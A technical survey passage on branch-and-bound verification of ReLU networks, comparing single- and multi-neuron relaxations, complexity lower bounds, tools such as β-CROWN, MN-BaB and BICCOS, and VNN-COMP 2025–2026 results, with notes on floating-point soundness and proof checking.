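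With three inputs, Triangle starts from an upper bound of 1.9. If the verifier splits the first neuron first, both pieces have a bound of 1.5, and each needs another split, which makes four pieces.

Now suppose the verifier splits the last neuron, ρ(y_2 − x3), first. Where this neuron is off, the output is x3, which is at most 1, so the verifier closes the piece without another split. The first neuron is still unstable there, but y_2 no longer affects the output. Where the last neuron is on, the output is y_2, with a bound of 1.5. One more split reduces this to x1 or x2, making three pieces in total.

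If the verifier splits the neurons of a d-input maximum from back to front, each split leaves one piece that needs no further splitting and one that is a maximum with one fewer input, so it finishes with d pieces. If it splits from the front, it still needs 2^(d−1) pieces, because every piece has a bound of at least 1.5 until the verifier splits its last neuron.

| Inputs | Triangle, first neuron first | Triangle, last neuron first | P1 |
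|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 512 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 20 | 1 |

Every order of neuron splits needs at least d pieces. One branch of the split tree has every split neuron on. If some neuron on this branch is still unsplit and all inputs are 1, the neuron's triangle lets the running maximum rise from 1 to at least 1.5, and the later neurons can pass this value on to the output. The verifier therefore has to split all d − 1 neurons along this branch, and a tree with a branch of that length has at least d closed pieces.

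For max, the gap is at least d pieces versus 1 in any branching order. It becomes exponential only with a bad order or a rule that ignores proved bounds. The exponential gap is correct for partition complexity, which is a worst case by definition, but it is weak evidence about a verifier with a reasonable branching rule.

The simple rule of always splitting the neuron with the thickest triangle finds the good order and leads to d pieces. If the relaxation allows y_i any value from 0 to U, the next neuron's triangle has thickness U/(U + 1) at 0. U grows from one neuron to the next, so the last neuron has the thickest triangle.

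A rule that looks one step ahead can miss this. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes filtered smart branching as choosing a few candidate neurons with a cheap score and then simulating one split on each. For max of four inputs, the simulated splits would give these upper bounds:

| Neuron split | Bound where it is off | Bound where it is on |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1.9 | 1.9 |
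| second | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| third | 1 | 1.9 |

If the rule compares only the worse of the two bounds, the three neurons tie. Comparing the better bound as well breaks the tie and correctly selects the third neuron.

*Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on choosing splits by reinforcement learning, gives a similar example with a small network. Turning one neuron off forces a second neuron off too, and this contradicts the condition the verifier is trying to satisfy. A verifier that splits the first neuron can discard that whole branch immediately, while one that starts with the second has to continue.

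A good order helps even when the verifier isn't given the threshold of 1 in advance. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a search for the global minimum that discards any piece whose lower bound is above the best value found so far. A search for the maximum can likewise discard any piece whose upper bound is no higher than the best value found. Evaluating the network at (1, …, 1) gives 1, so the verifier can then discard every piece with an upper bound of 1. It finds the exact maximum after closing the same d pieces.

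### How many activation patterns a network has

For a verifier that splits until every neuron is stable, the number of activation patterns determines how much work there is. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d, this grows only like n^d. A hundred neurons with two inputs have at most 5,051 patterns. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, however, the sum is 2^n, so for 784 pixels and 100 neurons the formula offers no improvement.

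Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this geometry to build a verifier. For networks with one hidden layer, they divide the input space with hyperplanes, and the number of subproblems is polynomial in the number of neurons if the rest of the problem stays fixed. They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, another special architecture.

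Depth can produce all 2^n patterns even with a single input. Consider the function

t(x) = 2ρ(x) − 4ρ(x − ½)

on [0, 1], which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it L times gives a zigzag with 2^L straight pieces. The neuron ρ(x) is stable, since its input is never negative, so each application adds only one unstable neuron. L unstable neurons in sequence therefore have 2^L patterns, whereas L neurons in one hidden layer with one input have at most L + 1.

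Triangle nevertheless bounds this zigzag exactly without splitting. Let p be the relaxed output of ρ(x − ½). The triangle constraints put p between max(0, x − ½) and x/2, so 2x − 4p lies between 0 and 1, which is the true range of t. The next application of t therefore has the same input interval, [0, 1], and the calculation repeats. With L = 20 there are 1,048,576 patterns, so a verifier that splits until every neuron is stable would have to verify more than a million pieces, while Triangle needs only one.

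P1's stopping rule can be just as inefficient on this network. If the rule requires the images directly after ReLU layers to be convex, as in Algorithm 1, P1 also cuts at every bend and closes 2^L pieces, because the pair (ρ(x), ρ(x − ½)) traces a bent line. If the rule covers only the images after affine maps, as in Proposition 5.3, P1 closes one piece.

The zigzag also depends on carefully chosen weights. If t is replaced with t/2, which peaks at ½, the neuron in every later application never receives a positive input. Only the first application then has an unstable neuron, so the network has two patterns however deep it is. A worst-case formula can therefore be far from the number of patterns in a particular network, which is one reason to study averages, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) did.

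Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a region in common use, and the count can depend on which one is used. Their example is a network with two inputs and six ReLUs that has seven activation patterns. Two of these occur only on rays, where some ReLU inputs are exactly 0, so five patterns occupy an area. The function that the network computes has only three linear pieces.

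A verifier does not need separate pieces for such rays, because they lie on the boundaries of larger pieces. Such ties are a second problem for the February inequality. The network ρ(x) + ρ(−x) on [−1, 1] has three patterns, including the one at x = 0, but a single split gives two pieces on which both neurons are stable.

Computing the number of regions in advance is generally infeasible. For one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, but finding the exact number is #P-hard. (#P is the class of problems that count the solutions of an NP problem.) With two or more hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one region is already NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number within an exponential factor. For three of the six definitions of a region,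 Stargalla and colleagues show that an algorithm can count the regions in polynomial space, though this may still take exponential time.

### Networks that need exponentially many pieces

The maximum function does not settle whether a good branching order always avoids exponential growth. For integer programs, the answer is no. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, construct instances for which every branching tree is exponentially large, even when the trees may use general disjunctions, which split on a whole-number combination of the variables instead of one variable at a time. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) cites other integer programs that need exponentially large trees when the solver splits on single variables, but only polynomially large ones with general disjunctions.

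There seems to be no published lower bound of this kind for ReLU networks, but one is easy to derive for Triangle. Take n separate pairs of inputs (a_i, b_i), all between 0 and 1, and let the network add up their maxima:

f = Σ_i (b_i + ρ(a_i − b_i)).

The true maximum of f is n. The pairs share no inputs, so Triangle bounds each term separately, by 1 if its neuron has been split and by 1.5 if it hasn't. With k unsplit neurons, the upper bound on a piece is n + k/2. To prove that f is at most n, the verifier has to split all n neurons on every branch, which produces 2^n pieces whatever the order of the splits, while P1 needs only one piece.

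Cutting the domain in other ways doesn't help either, even if the verifier may divide it into any closed convex polytopes. If neuron i is unstable on a piece that contains the point where all inputs are 1, its triangle relaxation allows a positive output at that point, where the true output is 0, and the bound exceeds n. So every neuron must be stable on such a piece, which means the order of a_i and b_i is fixed there for every pair. But all 2^n combinations of orders occur arbitrarily close to the point, so finitely many closed pieces can cover them only if each combination has its own piece containing the point.

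The number of pieces falls quickly if the property leaves some slack. For 20 pairs, proving f ≤ 20 takes 1,048,576 pieces with neuron splits. Proving f ≤ 25 takes 1,024, because the verifier can leave ten neurons unsplit on each branch, and f ≤ 30 needs no split. The tree is exponential because it combines cases from independent terms. A verifier that bounded each term separately would need two pieces per pair, or 40 in total.

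Large trees also produce long proofs. Marabou, a verifier that can output a proof of its result, records the proof as a tree. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which could be exponential in the number of neurons.

No branching rule can keep all such trees small unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Suppose that every true property had a tree with polynomially many pieces when the verifier uses Triangle. The splits, together with the multipliers that prove each linear programming bound, would then form a short proof checkable in polynomial time. But *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so short proofs for all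 true properties would imply NP = coNP. The argument covers every branching order, since the proof could state the best one.

It doesn't carry over to P1, which needs only one piece to bound any network with one hidden layer exactly. All the difficulty is then in bounding that piece.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases don't depend on exact coincidences among the weights and persist when the weights change slightly. The technical report starts from logical formulas made of m clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three conditions holds. A network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause represents each formula. When all inputs are 0 or 1, a true clause adds ⅓ to the output and a false one adds nothing. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the network's maximum output is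 ⅓ times the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from those where every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, and the threshold 19m/60 is halfway between them. Soltanalian adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^(−11), about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The noise may shift the output by an amount that grows with m, but the distance to the threshold also grows with m. The answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

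It follows that no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. If a branch-and-bound verifier spends only polynomial time on each subproblem, including choosing the next split, then its expected number of subproblems can't always be polynomial either. The theorem concerns running time, though, so there might be small trees that no fast branching rule can find. It also concerns networks built to be hard to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard too.

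## Choosing between tighter bounds and more splits

The running time of branch and bound is the number of subproblems times the average time to bound one. Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems but take longer to compute. Suppose one relaxation takes c times as long per subproblem as another. If each level of splits doubles the number of subproblems, the slower relaxation saves time only if it lets the verifier stop more than log₂ c levels earlier. For c = 32, that means more than five levels.

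For the sum of 20 maxima, P1 needs one subproblem and Triangle needs about a million, so P1 is faster overall unless its subproblem takes more than about a million times as long as each of Triangle's. On a large network, however, computing even one P1 bound is usually infeasible.

### The size of the hulls

P1 has to compute a convex hull for every ReLU layer. If a layer has n inputs that vary independently over [−1, 1], the hull is a product of n triangles. Only 3n inequalities describe it, but it has 3^n corners (about 5 × 10^47 for n = 100), so an algorithm that builds the hull from its corners would be impractical for large n.

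When the inputs depend on each other, the number of inequalities can also become very large. Suppose a layer passes on a vector x that ranges over a box and also has one unstable neuron with input w·x + b. The hull then includes the upper bounds that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues described. If x has twenty coordinates, there are up to 1,847,560 of them.

P1 also needs the relaxed set expressed in the previous layer's outputs alone, so it has to eliminate all earlier variables. Mao and colleagues mention the Fourier–Motzkin algorithm for this. It eliminates a variable by pairing every inequality that bounds it from below with every one that bounds it from above. If there are 50 of each, eliminating the variable produces 2,500 inequalities, and eliminating a second variable can produce more than 1.5 million. Many of these are redundant, but identifying them takes further computation.

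P1 is exact on networks with one hidden layer, and exact verification is already coNP-hard for them. So unless P = NP, no algorithm, including a better hull algorithm, can compute P1's bounds in polynomial time on every network.

### Using only some of the constraints

Practical verifiers approximate P1 by keeping a manageable number of constraints. k-ReLU does this with small groups of neurons. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight on-off combinations. That makes at most about 1.3 million cases, compared with about 10^30 for the whole layer. PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) also uses groups but approximates their hulls.

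Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' verifiers instead add constraints only when a solution violates them. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues compare the two approaches in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. Neither approach is always tighter in theory, but they report that using groups of neurons gave better results in PRIMA's experiments.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removes the restriction to one layer. Its method, GCP-CROWN, accepts linear constraints on any neurons in the network and on the variables z that encode whether each ReLU is on.

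### Cheap bounds and many splits

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the relaxation simple and computes its bounds without a linear programming solver. To find a lower bound, it writes the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer and works backwards. Where the expression contains a term a·ρ(v) with an unstable neuron, it replaces ρ(v) with a line. If a is positive, it uses αv for some slope α between 0 and 1, which never exceeds ρ(v). If a is negative, it uses the upper edge of the triangle. Affine layers are substituted exactly. The result is a linear function of the network's inputs, and its minimum over a box is at a corner that the signs of the coefficients determine.

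Every choice of slopes gives a correct bound, so the verifier can adjust them by gradient ascent to get a tighter one. It enforces splits in a similar way. Take the network ρ(x1 − x2) on the unit square, and the subproblem where the ReLU is on. The output there is x1 − x2, with a true minimum of 0, but minimising over the whole square gives −1 because it ignores the condition x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The verifier therefore subtracts a multiple β of x1 − x2, with β ≥ 0. This can only lower the output on the subproblem, so the minimum of

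(x1 − x2) − β(x1 − x2)

over the square is still a correct lower bound. It equals −|1 − β|, which is −½ for β = ½ and exactly 0 for β = 1. A poor multiplier makes the bound loose but never false. It also means that the bounds are exact only if the verifier finds the best multipliers, even when no unstable neurons are left.

The backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once. Zhang and colleagues report that bound propagation can be 100 to 1,000 times faster than giving the verification problem directly to a standard solver, especially on large networks. A 1,000-fold speedup makes up for about ten extra levels of splits.

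Splitting works best when each split simplifies the problem substantially. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, fixing one of them may barely change the bound. Zhang and colleagues found instances where leading verifiers timed out but a general mixed-integer solver succeeded fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. They attribute much of the difference to the solver's cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation.

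### Multi-neuron constraints in the subproblems

Ferrari and colleagues designed MN-BaB to need fewer splits. It first bounds each subproblem with DeepPoly and then refines the bound with multi-neuron constraints from PRIMA. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, as the splits do in β-CROWN, so the whole computation still runs on a GPU.

The multipliers also help choose the next split. A constraint with a large multiplier strongly affects the bound. MN-BaB's branching rule, called ACS, adds up the influence of all constraints on each neuron's input and output, and splits the neuron with the highest total. A second rule divides the expected improvement by the number of arithmetic operations needed to recompute the bounds after the split. A split in a late layer needs fewer operations because the bounds for earlier layers stay the same.

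The comparison below dates from 2022. ERAN combines PRIMA with a partial mixed-integer encoding. The ResNets classify CIFAR10 images and were tested on 100 images with pixel changes of up to 1/255. The other two networks were tested on 1,000 images. The last column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which no attack succeeded, which is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

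| Network | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB with ACS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 73.2% in 38 s | 71.6% in 46 s | 70.3% in 26 s | 73.2% |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 48.2% in 128 s | 50.3% in 55 s | 51.5% in 37 s | 55.0% |
| ResNet6-A | 45% in 115 s | 52% in 263 s | 55% in 171 s | 75% |
| ResNet6-B | 66% in 49 s | 67% in 106 s | 67% in 38 s | 71% |
| ResNet8-A | 11% in 363 s | 18% in 497 s | 23% in 371 s | 70% |

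(Times are averages per image. For the first two networks, the β-CROWN figures come from its own paper, so the times may not be comparable.)

On the small MNIST network, ERAN's mixed-integer approach settled every image and beat both branch-and-bound methods. MN-BaB did best on the larger networks, although the "up to 28%" improvement in its paper's abstract means 23 images instead of 18 on ResNet8-A. OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses the constraints of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, proved slightly more than β-CROWN on ConvBig, reaching 50.6% in 42 seconds per image.

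Ferrari and colleagues also measured how much each part of MN-BaB contributes. On ResNet6-A without any branching, the multi-neuron constraints raised the number of verified images from 30 to 39, but the average time went from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. That is a factor of 33, so the constraints have to save slightly more than five levels of splits. On ResNet6-B, which has the same architecture but stronger regularisation, the factor was about 6. (Both factors probably understate the cost of refining a bound, since the averages include images for which DeepPoly was enough.)

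The constraints more than made up for this on both networks. MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems to prove the same bound with them than without them. ACS reduced the number by another factor of 10 to 100 on most properties.

The gains in verified images were much smaller. With the same branching rule, BaBSR, the constraints raised the number of images verified on ResNet6-A from 42 to 47 and lowered the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. Ferrari and colleagues credit the constraints with verifying 20% more images, but that comparison also changes the branching rule. The effect on running time varied widely between images. The constraints and ACS made little difference on easy properties, but without them the verifier took up to 33 times as long on some hard ones. Images that time out both with and without the constraints also make the difference in average time smaller.

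### Cuts from a solver and from finished subproblems

Zhang and colleagues run a mixed-integer solver on the CPU with branching switched off and use it only to generate cuts. Meanwhile, bound propagation explores subproblems on the GPU and uses the cuts as they become available. The solver often can't verify a large network by itself, but it can still find useful cuts quickly.

These cuts can do more than approximate P1, because they only have to hold for values that the real network produces. The running example f = 2|h1 − 1| + 2|h2 − ½| on [−1, 1] shows the difference, though the calculation is not from the paper. Let r = ρ(h1 − 1) be one of the neurons in the second layer. Since h1 = x + 1, r equals ρ(x), which is h2. So r ≥ h2 is a valid cut, and with it

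f ≥ 2r + 2|h2 − ½| ≥ 2h2 + 1 − 2h2 = 1.

One cut makes the lower bound exact without any splits. P1 cannot use this cut, because its relaxed set contains the spurious point h1 = 1, h2 = ½, where r is 0. However, the solver is not guaranteed to find a helpful cut.

In 2022, GCP-CROWN became the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, taking less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 competition.

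BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, gets its cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already closed. Suppose it has proved the property wherever neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. It no longer has to consider z1 = 1 together with z2 = 0, and it can exclude this combination everywhere else with

z1 − z2 ≤ 0.

In any subproblem where neuron 1 is on, the cut forces neuron 2 on without another split. BICCOS also tries to base each cut on fewer splits. If the proof works without the split on neuron 2, the cut becomes z1 ≤ 0 and excludes every input that turns neuron 1 on. Unlike GCP-CROWN's cuts, BICCOS's cuts may exclude inputs that the network can receive. This is safe because the verifier has already proved the property for those inputs, but it must discard the cuts if the property changes.

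### Do all methods use single-neuron bounds?

Several branch-and-bound (BaB) verifiers use multi-neuron constraints to bound their subproblems, although the fifth version of Mao and colleagues' paper says that "All existing BaB methods apply single-neuron relaxations for bounding the subproblems." MN-BaB, which the paper cites, was already using them in 2022. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also use cuts that link several neurons, and OVAL's constraints count as multi-neuron under Mao and colleagues' own definition.

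Many branch-and-bound verifiers rely mainly on single-neuron bounds. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard approach as bounding each unstable neuron with one upper line and one adjustable lower line. The paper presents the choice of splits as the key to handling larger networks.

Mao and colleagues' suggestion to use multi-neuron bounds more often in branch and bound is still reasonable. Their theorem concerns P1, which nobody runs on large networks, so the best evidence for the suggestion is the measured subproblem counts for MN-BaB.

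### Tightening the bounds for a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce computation by choosing only two or three neurons for joint constraints. They choose them with an adapted branching rule, because the neurons most worth splitting are often those whose relaxation is too loose. For each constraint, their method computes a bound for each on-off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest, so that the constraint holds in every case.

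The number of constraints grows quickly even for a small group of neurons. Shmuel and Katz give each neuron a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, with at least two coefficients nonzero, which produces 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

The method was added to Marabou and tested on 344 robustness queries for small networks trained on MNIST, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. It was compared with DeepPoly and with a version that builds joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons.

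| Initial bounds in Marabou | Queries solved | Average time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The averages cover different sets of queries, so the number solved is a better guide. The benefit was largest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. DeepPoly alone was faster on several dozen easy queries, where the extra constraints were unnecessary. On one network with bilinear and softmax layers, however, constraining nearly all neurons worked best, solving all 36 queries, while the selective method solved 29.

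All these versions use the joint constraints only before the first split. For every later subproblem, Marabou returns to DeepPoly because repeating the multi-neuron step would take too long. The subproblems therefore have single-neuron bounds, as Mao and colleagues describe, but start from tighter intervals.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common benchmarks with hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended one (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were thirteen tools, and the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The results below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026).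 The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved about 94% of the instances. It combines β-CROWN with cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and for smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer solver. Its win therefore doesn't show whether cheap bounds or tight ones matter more. Ladner and colleagues write that the best tools again combined bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which came second, has a similar range of methods. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

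SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how far a verifier gets without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation, and gives up if neither settles the property. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Part of this gap exists because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks.

α,β-CROWN also includes GenBaB, presented at the TACAS conference in 2025, which extends branch and bound to activations other than ReLU. For each possible split, it estimates the resulting output bound from linear bounds it has already computed. Splitting the input interval of a sigmoid makes its relaxation tighter, but the function remains curved on every piece, however small. Branch and bound of this kind is therefore complete only for piecewise linear activations.

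One of the 2026 benchmarks, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to make them harder to verify without changing their function. It does this by making stable neurons unstable. A simple way to get this effect is to take a stable neuron with input v in [0, 1] and replace it with

½ + ρ(v − ½) − ρ(½ − v).

The expression ρ(v) − ρ(−v) always equals v, but both ReLUs are unstable, so at v = ½ the Triangle relaxation allows any value from ¼ to ¾. A joint constraint on the two ReLUs removes this error, because ρ(t) − ρ(−t) = t is a linear equation.

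Another new benchmark uses six networks trained to be easy to certify with MTL-IBP, a method that combines IBP with adversarial attacks. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The 2,994 that timed out took about 35 days of computation. Mao and colleagues expect training with multi-neuron relaxations to be more effective, but they leave practical algorithms to future work. Such training would have to recompute the tighter bounds as the weights change.

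### Checking a verifier's answer

A timeout means that the verifier has no answer, and it says nothing about whether the property holds. VNN-COMP gives such a result 0 points, compared with 10 for a correct answer and −150 for an incorrect one. Two of Kaulen's CIFAR10 networks show why the difference matters:

| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
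| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

Either network could be more robust, because the ranges overlap. Counting timeouts as failures would make the narrower network look more robust.

An input that attains a verifier's bound proves that the bound is exact, even if the bound doesn't come from a linear program. MN-BaB runs the network on the corner of the input box that minimises the final linear function in its backward pass. If the output there is negative, the corner is a counterexample to a property that requires a positive output.

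All these guarantees assume arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round. In real arithmetic, the network ρ(x + 2^24) − 2^24 returns x on [½, 1], so its minimum is ½. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24 for every x in this interval, so the network always returns 0. A verifier could correctly prove that the output stays above 0.4 in real arithmetic, yet the deployed network would violate this bound on every input. Rounding errors are usually much smaller, but they can still matter when a bound is close to the threshold.

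A verifier's own calculations can also introduce errors. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up can protect the bounds from these errors. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU. Even then, the deployed network may round differently from the model the verifier analysed.

VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample. A counterexample's input must now satisfy its constraints exactly. A tool still gets full points if the network's output misses the required values by at most 10^−4, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the software runs the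 network.

Verifiers also have bugs. The 2026 report counts 94 results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks test for such errors directly. One uses networks that encode logical formulas with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

A claim that no counterexample exists is hard to check without a proof, so a proof-producing verifier such as Marabou records its splits and the multipliers it used to derive each bound. In the earlier example with ρ(x1 − x2), the proof for the subproblem where the ReLU is on consists of the multiplier β = 1. A separate program only has to confirm that (x1 − x2) − 1·(x1 − x2) is 0. That program can use exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors in the check, though not in the deployed network.

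Tighter relaxations make such proofs more complicated. A checker can recompute a triangle relaxation from the neuron's interval, but every multi-neuron constraint needs its own proof. For a group of three ReLUs, this proof may require checking eight cases. A BICCOS cut depends on the proof of the subproblem it came from, and a cut from a mixed-integer solver requires a record of how the solver derived it. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.
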